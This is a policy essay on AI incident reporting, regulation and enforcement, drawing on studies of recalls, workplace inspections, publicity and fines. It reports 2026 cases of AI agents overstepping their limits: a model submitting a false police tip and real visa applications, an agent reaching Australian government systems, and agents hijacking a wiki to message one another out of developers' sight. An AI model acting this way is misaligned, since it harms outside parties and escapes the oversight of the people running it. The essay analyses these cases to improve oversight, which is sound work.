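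*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), from the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, defines a "control incident" as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise its operator's limits or human oversight. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.) Such an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. The definition excludes events in which an attacker tricked the agent, because their primary cause is different. A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

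This is the best of these definitions for improving a model, because it covers bad behaviour that did no damage. The document also recommends that companies keep evidence, set up a channel for warnings from outsiders, and work with independent auditors. But it is voluntary, and its recovery stage focuses on *containment*, the technical barriers that keep agents inside their permitted environment. A company could follow that advice without changing whatever in the model's training made it try to leave that environment.

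Congress may still write binding national rules. *Congress moves at tech pace* describes the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill on oversight, independent evaluation and reporting. Two members of the House introduced it with four cosponsors on 23 July 2026.

### A false police tip and 20 visa applications

In an automated test on 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 invented example tasks and carried them out on randomly selected web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for tips. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description of the killer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to create accounts, enter personal data or make purchases, but had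 not ruled out submitting forms. The police website marked the tip as spam, and it never reached the detectives.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic's own report gives the second date as 8 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

In another test, Anthropic asked a model to fill in a practice copy of a government visa application form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on the State Department's website and submitted that instead. It did this once in May and 19 times in August. The department processed none of the applications and said nobody had compromised its systems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) reports that Anthropic informed the department on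 8 October.

The dates show where the time went in these cases and in a third, in which an OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems.

| Event in 2026 | Happened | Developer found it | Authority told | Time to find | Time from finding to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False police tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 72 days | 9 days |
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | Late September | 8 October | About four months for the first | Up to two weeks |
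| Australian systems | 18 June | Mid-August | 10 September | About two months | About four weeks |

Anthropic took eight times as long to find the false tip as to report it. A reporting deadline normally starts when the company discovers an incident, so complying with a 72-hour rule would have cut the 81-day delay by only six days. Earlier detection would have helped far more. If Anthropic had noticed the first visa application in May, it could have prevented the other 19.

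If a company's duty to report an incident starts when it discovers the incident, the company also has a reason not to look too hard. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by requiring developers to search the records of agents with internet access within, say, 30 days. Anthropic would then have had to find the May application before August.

In response, Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked, and began moving its agents to more tightly controlled systems. It also built a tool that blocked every reported case when the company replayed it. Anthropic attributed most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, much like the OpenAI agents that rarely gave up on impossible tasks. According to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*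 (2026), the company said it was changing its training to make this less likely, but conceded that alignment training was not yet enough by itself.

No reporting law seems to have prompted those changes. Anthropic found the incidents through its own review and described its response on 9 October, the day it briefed the White House. Officials may have influenced the publication, since they told the company that day that they expected "immediate and full transparency". In their statement, they said that reporting was "not optional" for any AI company, but did not name a penalty. The White House's new task force on advanced AI later chose Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design the reporting process.

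Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the government's AI testing centre, welcomed the disclosure but said it showed the need for outside verification. Anthropic says its tool blocked all the cases, but so far the public has no independent confirmation of this and no published result for the new training.

### OpenAI's reports to Australia and the EU

On 18 June an OpenAI model found a way to run its own instructions on a server behind a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the model reached four government systems in all. OpenAI discovered this in mid-August, when it reviewed earlier training and tests after the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the model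 had reached patients' records.

OpenAI waited until 10 September to tell the agency concerned, and then sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox. The company says it wanted to finish its investigation and give a detailed account, but should have shared its early findings sooner. It apologised and agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

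Companies should send both a prompt warning and a complete report. A government needs the warning at once to close the hole and check for damage, but explaining why the model behaved that way can take months. A law that speeds up reports achieves little if nobody who receives them is responsible for acting on them. The Australian agency was also slow. Staff read the email on 11 September, alerted the country's cyber-intelligence agency four days later, and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September.

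The German case tests the EU's law more directly. Over about two months, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki, wrote roughly 18,000 posts and used it to pass messages to one another. Outside researchers discovered the activity. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, although its leaders had known for weeks, and later sent the European Commission an incident report. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that the Commission would not say when the report was filed. Outsiders need that date to judge whether OpenAI filed it "without undue delay".

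It is also unclear which duty OpenAI was fulfilling. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm, so the 5-day and 15-day deadlines may not apply. The law may also not cover research models. OpenAI may have reported more than the law required, or reported late.

A Commission spokesperson said that incident reports were "not just a tick-box" and that companies had to be precise about the measures they intended to take. The Commission is right to ask for precision, because a promise to "improve safeguards" could mean anything from a new filter to new training rewards. OpenAI's report is not public, so outsiders cannot tell what it promised. The Commission said it remained in close contact with the company.

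### Near misses and the number of reports

Researchers mostly agree that reporting should include near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) draws on nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries and defines an incident as an event that caused or could have caused real-world harm. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a GovAI policy brief by Zaheed Kara (September 2026), proposes extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, testing and internal use. This change would close the gap in California's law and cover all the 2026 cases above.

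Near misses happen more often than disasters, so developers can learn from them before anyone is hurt. They also show what a model tends to do, even when luck or a safeguard prevents harm. An automatic spam filter kept the false tip from reaching the detectives, but it did not make the model's behaviour any safer.

Reports of near misses could swamp a small agency. Suppose a developer's agents complete ten million tasks a month and harmlessly cross a boundary in one of every 10,000. That makes 1,000 reports a month from a single company. If each report took an official one working day, the agency would need about 50 people to keep up. NASA's staff have struggled to process the reports they get from pilots, and few state offices have any experience with AI training.

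An agency could manage this by requiring less detail for minor incidents. Serious incidents would need a prompt report and a full investigation, while companies could group minor near misses in a monthly summary, as drug makers do with less serious side effects. The federal practices recommend that companies score incidents by severity, which would help separate the serious from the minor. But companies would do the first scoring themselves and could mark an embarrassing failure as minor, so inspectors would have to check a random sample of the minor cases.

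Another approach is to let anyone report, as medical regulators do and as some researchers want for AI. CSET has argued for a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting. The German wiki is a good argument for accepting reports from outsiders, since they noticed what the developer had not disclosed. But members of the public can only report what they see, so they could not have reported the visa applications, which looked like any others. Many would also blame a model for their own errors.

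### Independent investigation and trade secrets

A short incident report cannot explain why training produced a behaviour. GovAI therefore recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. EU law does not require such investigations. GovAI also recommends rules on what data developers must preserve, and better ways to trace an agent to the company that runs it. If the owner of a hacked website could identify the developer from the agent's traffic, the public would not have to wait for the developer to search its own logs.

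An investigator with legal powers could demand the reward settings, training records and other information that outsiders lacked when they examined the Hugging Face incident. The investigator could also repeat the failure under different conditions.

Companies object that such access would expose trade secrets. This concern is reasonable, because details of rewards and training tasks are among a developer's most valuable information. A public account of a successful break-in could also help an attacker repeat it. Anthropic withheld the names of most of the government bodies affected by its models, partly for security and partly at their request.

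Confidentiality solves most of this. Investigators could see everything but publish only their findings and recommendations. California already exempts incident reports from its public records law. However, confidentiality prevents outside researchers from checking the conclusions or learning from the details. An agency could recover some of that benefit by publishing a test for the failure, which other developers could run without knowing how the first company trained its model.

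Finding investigators is a harder problem, because the people who understand these systems best mostly work for the companies that build them or depend on those companies for access. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests giving government the resources to analyse reports and using independent auditors approved by regulators. Until there are enough independent experts, a law should reserve full investigations for a few incidents a year.

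### Lawsuits and safe harbours

A frank incident report describes what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers already knew. Hoefer (2026) warns in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the same facts would be just as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Companies that expect to be sued will therefore tend to report late and say little.

California's fine is too small to offset this. Suppose the facts in a report would raise a company's expected legal costs by $2 million. If the company doesn't report and the facts come out anyway, it faces the same legal costs plus a $1 million fine. Not reporting therefore costs less on average unless the chance of exposure is above two in three. That chance is probably much lower for an event recorded only in the company's own logs.

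GovAI proposes testing safe harbours for early and candid reports, and IAPS would protect companies from liability arising from taking part in the reporting scheme. IAPS would also punish negligent or deliberate misreporting. Without that penalty, a company could gain protection by filing a vague report and withholding the damaging facts.

The main argument against a safe harbour is that it could deprive victims of compensation. If an agent's tip had convinced the police to arrest an innocent person, that person should be able to sue. Boeing's conduct is also a reason not to give broad immunity to a company that controls most of the evidence against it. A narrower rule would keep the report out of court but leave the original logs, emails and test results available to plaintiffs, much as American law keeps crash investigators' reports out of lawsuits for damages. Companies would then lose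 little by writing an honest analysis, and could not use the report to keep the evidence out of court.

A safe harbour should also depend on speed. Anthropic's nine days and OpenAI's four weeks began only when each company found the problem. If protection required regular searches as well as prompt notice, developers would have a reason to find their failures early.

### Checking that the model has changed

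The last recommendation on GovAI's list is the most relevant to training. Developers would have to plan how to fix a failure, there would be follow-up to confirm that they carried out the plan, and the lessons would be shared with the rest of the industry. A developer can complete a plan that contains only superficial fixes, so the follow-up also has to examine how the model behaves.

For the visa applications, an inspector could build a practice form that always fails to load, give the model access to an imitation of the real website, and count how often it submits the form there instead. The inspector would test both the old and new models without the internet restrictions, since either would probably pass if it could not reach the site.

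Such a test has to be large or well targeted. If a model misbehaves once in 10,000 ordinary tasks, an inspector who tries 1,000 has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure, even if the developer has changed nothing. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure would take about 30,000 tries. Making the practice form fail every time should trigger the behaviour much more often and allow a smaller test. But the inspector needs to know what triggered the original failure, and the developer can explain that only if it investigated the cause and kept the records.

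## What studies of other industries found about fines, recalls, inspections and publicity

When Waymo or OpenAI fixed a fault after an authority stepped in, nobody could know what the company would have done otherwise. In industries with many firms and decades of records, researchers can compare companies that were penalized or inspected with similar companies that were not. These comparisons are a better guide to the effects of enforcement than any single case, though some are much fairer than others.

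### Whether carmakers learn from recalls

*The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning* (Haunschild and Rhee, 2004) found that voluntary recalls reduced carmakers' later involuntary recalls more than involuntary recalls did. This was partly because companies learned less deeply from the involuntary ones. The study covered every recall from 1966 to 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States. It tested whether a company studies a fault more seriously when it decides on the recall itself, or whether an order pushes a complacent company to search properly for the cause.

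However, a company can avoid ordered recalls by acting sooner on its own, without building better cars. Companies that recall voluntarily may also be better run to begin with. A voluntary recall can still be a response to pressure. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls*, found that news coverage affects voluntary recalls for severe defects but not ordered recalls. Waymo's school bus recall was voluntary, but a federal investigation had already begun. The finding therefore supports pressing companies to recall early more than it supports leaving them alone.

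In *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*, Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert (2013) followed 27 makes of car, which accounted for about 95% of American passenger car sales, from 1995 to 2011. For each make and year, they divided the number of cars recalled by the previous year's sales. They compared this ratio with the number of problems that owners of the make's new cars reported in a survey the following year, and with the make's injuries and recalls the year after that. The survey covered all of a make's new models, including those without a recall, so an improvement suggests that the company did more than repair the defective cars.

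When a car make recalled extra cars equal in number to a year's sales, owners later reported about 0.7 fewer problems per 100 new cars. Injuries caused by vehicle faults fell by 0.9 to 1.6 per million cars sold, depending on the calculation. The average was about 70 injuries per million, so this is a drop of 1% to 2%, which is small for a recall that large.

After a very large increase in recalls, equal to about four years' sales, car makes whose models shared a lot of parts and factories had 3.2 fewer problems per 100 cars, compared with 2.3 fewer at makes that shared less. Makes with a poor reputation also improved more than well-regarded ones. The researchers suspect that customers forgive respected brands more easily, so those brands have less reason to change.

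The main difficulty is that large recalls tend to come when quality is unusually bad and might have improved anyway. Kalaignanam and colleagues reduced this problem by studying changes within each make and accounting for its earlier record, but they could not assign recalls at random. Recalls also fix dangerous faults in cars already sold, so some of the fall in injuries would have happened even if the company had learned nothing.

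### Which near misses airlines learn from

People can take a near miss as evidence that their precautions work, whereas a plane crash clearly shows that something went wrong. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American airlines from 1990 to 2007, comparing each airline with itself over time. Airlines improved after accidents, whether their own or other airlines', and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses without a clear warning.

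In Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder*, Madsen explains that airlines learn from a near miss when it belongs to a recognised category that people know has caused accidents. The article cites Southwest Flight 1455, which made a steep, fast approach to Burbank in March 2000. The aircraft broke through a metal fence at the end of the runway, crossed a street and stopped near a petrol station. Such approaches had ended safely before, and investigators thought this one probably would have too if the runway had been longer.

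The airlines may have learned a little from the less obvious cases, since accidents are so rare that a small improvement would be hard to detect. But the pattern fits what happened at OpenAI in June 2026, when staff let a test continue after discovering that the agents had improvised a message board. Nobody had been hurt, and agents passing notes was not a type of event known to lead to disasters. A shared list of warning signs, like the federal definition of a control incident, could help staff recognise the next such case.

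### Random inspections

California's workplace safety regulator chose some firms in high-injury industries for inspection by lottery, which is the fairest way to measure an inspection's effect. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of the chosen workplaces with 409 similar ones, using records from 1996 to 2006. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.5% and the cost of injury claims by 26%. The study found no detectable change in sales, jobs, credit ratings or the survival of the firms.

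The comparison was less random than the title suggests. In a review with the same title, the US Department of Labor points out that the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn the 409 names, so they had to build their own comparison group by matching firms on industry, region and other features. Inspectors could also skip some of the workplaces on their list. The department rates the evidence as moderate.

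The same team later studied a true lottery that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used to choose workplaces for inspection. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes the results for 13,251 workplaces between 2001 and 2010, most of them with two to four times the national injury rate. Workplaces chosen for inspection had 3% fewer serious injuries over the year of the lottery and the next three. OSHA inspected about 80% of them, and for those the estimated reduction was 4%, or 0.8 injuries per inspection. At about $3,400 per inspection, OSHA spent roughly $4,250 for each serious injury it prevented.

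Even this result is uncertain. If inspections had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, slightly more than the 5% that researchers usually accept. But within the next three years OSHA also inspected 24% of the workplaces that had lost the lottery, which probably made the effect of inspections look smaller than it was.

The two studies cover different regulators and count injuries differently, so the second does not refute the first. But the second is larger and has a better comparison group, so a few per cent is the safer estimate of the effect of a single visit. Neither study separates the effect of the inspector's advice from that of the fines that can follow.

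### Publicity and its effect on other firms

From 2009, OSHA sent the local and trade press a release about any inspection whose penalties passed a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. Where the threshold was $40,000, a workplace with a $41,000 penalty was probably much like one with a $39,000 penalty, but OSHA would issue a press release only about the first. OSHA did not announce the threshold, so companies could not try to stay just below it.

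*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this gap to measure how press releases affected other companies. According to Duke's Sanford School of Public Policy, a release led to 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres, with a smaller effect up to 50 kilometres away. Fewer workers were injured or killed. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release does.

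The estimate of 210 inspections is less certain than the finding it is based on. Johnson's 2017 draft gave a conservative estimate of at least 40 inspections for the same 73% reduction. The study is also most informative about violations with penalties near the threshold, and it does not measure what a second or a hundredth press release would add once everyone expects them.

Other companies seem to have improved because they feared a reaction from their workers. The American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020) notes that workplaces improved in areas with strong unions but not in areas with weak ones. Customers can react too, as when Starbucks dropped a flavouring supplier a week after OSHA publicised the supplier's violations. Company lawyers said their clients worried more about appearing in a press release than about the fine, according to a former head of OSHA.

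### Penalties that rise until the company invests

The US Environmental Protection Agency can label a factory that repeatedly breaks air pollution rules a "high priority violator", which brings more inspections and larger fines until the factory fixes the problem. An oil refinery in Texas received this label in 2011 after a wrongly closed valve caused a leak. The next year it had another minor release, similar to some before the leak, and was fined twice as much as it would have been without the label. The refinery made two investments in pollution control, including better monitoring equipment, and lost the label in 2013.

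Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020), in *Escalation of Scrutiny*, estimated the effect of this system using more than 2.3 million quarterly records from 2007 to 2013, covering nearly all industrial plants in heavily polluting industries. They used the timing of plants' investments to estimate how much the plants wanted to avoid investing, being fined and receiving the label. They then simulated a system in which fines do not rise for the worst offenders. Under that system, pollution would have done 164% more damage if regulators had collected the same total in fines. To hold the damage at its actual level, regulators would have had to collect 519% more in fines.

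Rising penalties work better because plants differ in how much a repair costs them, and the regulator cannot see those costs. Many plants fix a problem after a warning or a small fine, so the regulator can save its heaviest penalties for those that do not, and a plant can escape them by investing. In an earlier version of the paper, Blundell and colleagues estimated that an average plant would pay the equivalent of a $10,900 fine to avoid carrying the label for three months, even without the extra fines and inspections. They also found that making penalties rise even more steeply would do little good.

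These results are simulated because the researchers had no American plants under a system without escalation to use for comparison. They assume that plants weigh future penalties against the cost of investing. This seems reasonable for a refinery or a large AI developer, since both employ people to make such calculations.

### When a fine becomes a price

A penalty can also make behaviour worse. In *A Fine is a Price* (2000), Gneezy and Rustichini studied Israeli day-care centres where parents sometimes arrived late, forcing a teacher to stay behind. They counted late parents for four weeks and then introduced a fine for twelve, according to their 1998 draft. The number of late parents rose significantly and did not fall when the fine ended. Parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting apparently came to see the extra time as a service they could buy.

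The details of the fine made this more likely. Living Economics notes that the fine was the same no matter how late parents were or how often they were late, and that centres added it to the monthly bill. Hardly anyone else knew who had been late, so parents had little reason to fear embarrassment.

The result may also be less general than its fame suggests. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues described a similar situation to people in an online survey. Those facing a fine expected to be late less often and seemed no less concerned about whether lateness was wrong. But people's predictions about an imaginary day-care centre are weaker evidence than the behaviour of real parents.

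The study is a poor guide to how large companies respond to fines, because a company already treats most costs as prices and its legal department doesn't feel guilt that a fine could replace. Individual engineers might feel less guilt about a safety failure if managers began to describe it as something the company had budgeted for. The study is of more practical use as a warning about small, fixed penalties, such as the tickets for school bus violations that Waymo paid in Austin while its cars kept driving. A fine that rises with each violation, or an order to stop, is much harder to treat as a fee.

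### How a weak safety rule can backfire

None of these studies observed AI developers. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical model in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* because they consider it "prohibitive" to test every way of regulating the industry in practice. In their model, one company makes a general-purpose AI model and a specialist firm adapts it, for example for hospitals. Each can spend money to make the product safer or better at its task, and they share the revenue. The regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both companies.

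In the simplest version, the two companies split the revenue equally. If *m* is the safety that the model maker contributes and *s* is the safety of the finished product, their profits from safety are:

maker: ½*s* − *m*²

specialist: ½*s* − (*s* − *m*)²

The squared terms are the costs, which rise faster the more a company contributes. Without any rule, each company contributes 0.25, because beyond that point extra safety costs it more than its half of the extra revenue. The finished product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company earns a profit of 0.1875 from safety.

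Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to sell a product with safety of at least 0.4, a standard the product already meets. The maker moves first and knows that the specialist must reach 0.4 whatever the maker contributes. If the maker contributes nothing, it has no costs and still gets half of the revenue from 0.4, a profit of 0.2. That is more than it made before, so it stops investing in safety. The specialist then does all the safety work and brings the product only up to the legal minimum.

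| Safety rule | Maker adds | Specialist adds | Final safety | Maker's profit from safety | Specialist's profit from safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Specialist must reach 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| Maker must reach 0.5 and specialist 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

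In this example, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist makes the product less safe. A lower minimum has no effect, and a higher one makes the product safer but leaves the specialist with the whole burden. The specialist accepts this only because it also earns money from the product's performance.

Strict rules for both companies produce the best result in the table. Safety doubles, and both companies earn more than without regulation. They could not have achieved this by agreement, because once the maker had finished its work, the specialist would gain by doing less than it had promised. The maker would expect that and do less too. A legal minimum for both removes the specialist's incentive to break its promise.

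Laufer and colleagues prove that a weak rule for the specialist can backfire whenever costs follow this squared pattern and both companies would invest in safety and performance without regulation. In simulations, such a rule could still backfire when the companies were allowed to renegotiate how they share revenue. Rules that applied only to the maker never backfired.

The argument depends on several assumptions. The specialist must be able to replace whatever safety work the maker leaves out. A hospital software firm may be able to train a model to refuse certain requests, but it can't easily remove dangerous knowledge the model learned in pretraining. The argument also assumes that the law is enforced perfectly and that the specialist never makes the model less safe, although further training sometimes weakens a model's safeguards. Most of the analysis considers one maker and one specialist,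 with no competitors. A company that both trains the model and sells the product, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, has no specialist to pass the work to.

In this model the maker cuts its effort, which is a more pessimistic result than in Tsoy's model, where higher accident costs for downstream firms left the base model's safety training unchanged. Both results are reasons to place some duties directly on the company that trains the model. A regulator should also check how safe products already are before it sets a minimum, since a weak minimum can lead the maker to do less.

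The people who enforce a rule also need the right incentives. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) models a market in which governments license private inspectors to check AI companies. If inspectors earn money only by catching unsafe companies, they have little reason to pay for better tests, because companies that expect good inspections behave safely and leave them nothing to catch. *Both Eyes Open* recommends paying inspectors regularly and withholding the money when they miss something they should have found.

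### What should carry over to AI developers

The advantage of shared parts probably applies even more strongly to AI. A carmaker has to carry a lesson from one model of car to the next, while an AI developer may sell dozens of products that use the same base model, so one good repair to that model's training can improve them all. It is clearer that sharing spreads lessons quickly than that it improves products on average, because a bad update can also harm all of them at once.

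Penalties that rise with each repeat violation should also transfer well to AI, because they suit companies that plan ahead and know much more than the regulator about the cost of a fix. But developers update their models often, and one could argue that a failure in this week's model is a first offence because last week's model no longer exists. To count repeat violations, the law would have to define them by what the product does, regardless of version.

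Studies of workplace inspections found an encouraging but modest effect, a drop of a few per cent in serious injuries from visits that may be years apart. A regulator could test an AI model at every major release with far less effort per test. Each test would also give the developer a precise target, which is useful if the test covers the underlying failure but harmful if the company trains the model only to pass it. That kind of training has no equivalent for a physical hazard such as a missing factory guardrail.

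Johnson's estimate is the least likely to apply to AI developers. Local managers learned something new about their neighbours from OSHA's press releases, whereas every leading AI developer hears about a rival's scandal within hours. There are also too few leading developers for one release to influence hundreds of others. Publicity may still work through employees, even if the size of the effect differs, because skilled AI researchers are hard to replace and could press their employers for changes, much as union members did.

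The small number of AI developers also makes the effect of enforcement hard to measure. A trial with 13,251 workplaces could barely detect a 3% improvement, and nobody could run such a trial with half a dozen developers. But researchers can measure a single AI model far more precisely than a factory, by giving the old and new versions the same 10,000 tasks.

A regulator could use this to run a fair experiment inside one company. Suppose it knows of 40 ways a model fails. It could report 20 of them, chosen at random, to the developer with a deadline and a penalty, keep the other 20 secret, and test all 40 six months later. If only the reported failures improve, enforcement worked, but the company fixed only what it was told to fix. If all 40 improve about equally, the developer might have found a common cause, or the new model might simply be better. The method would not suit dangerous failures,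 which a regulator could not responsibly keep secret for six months.
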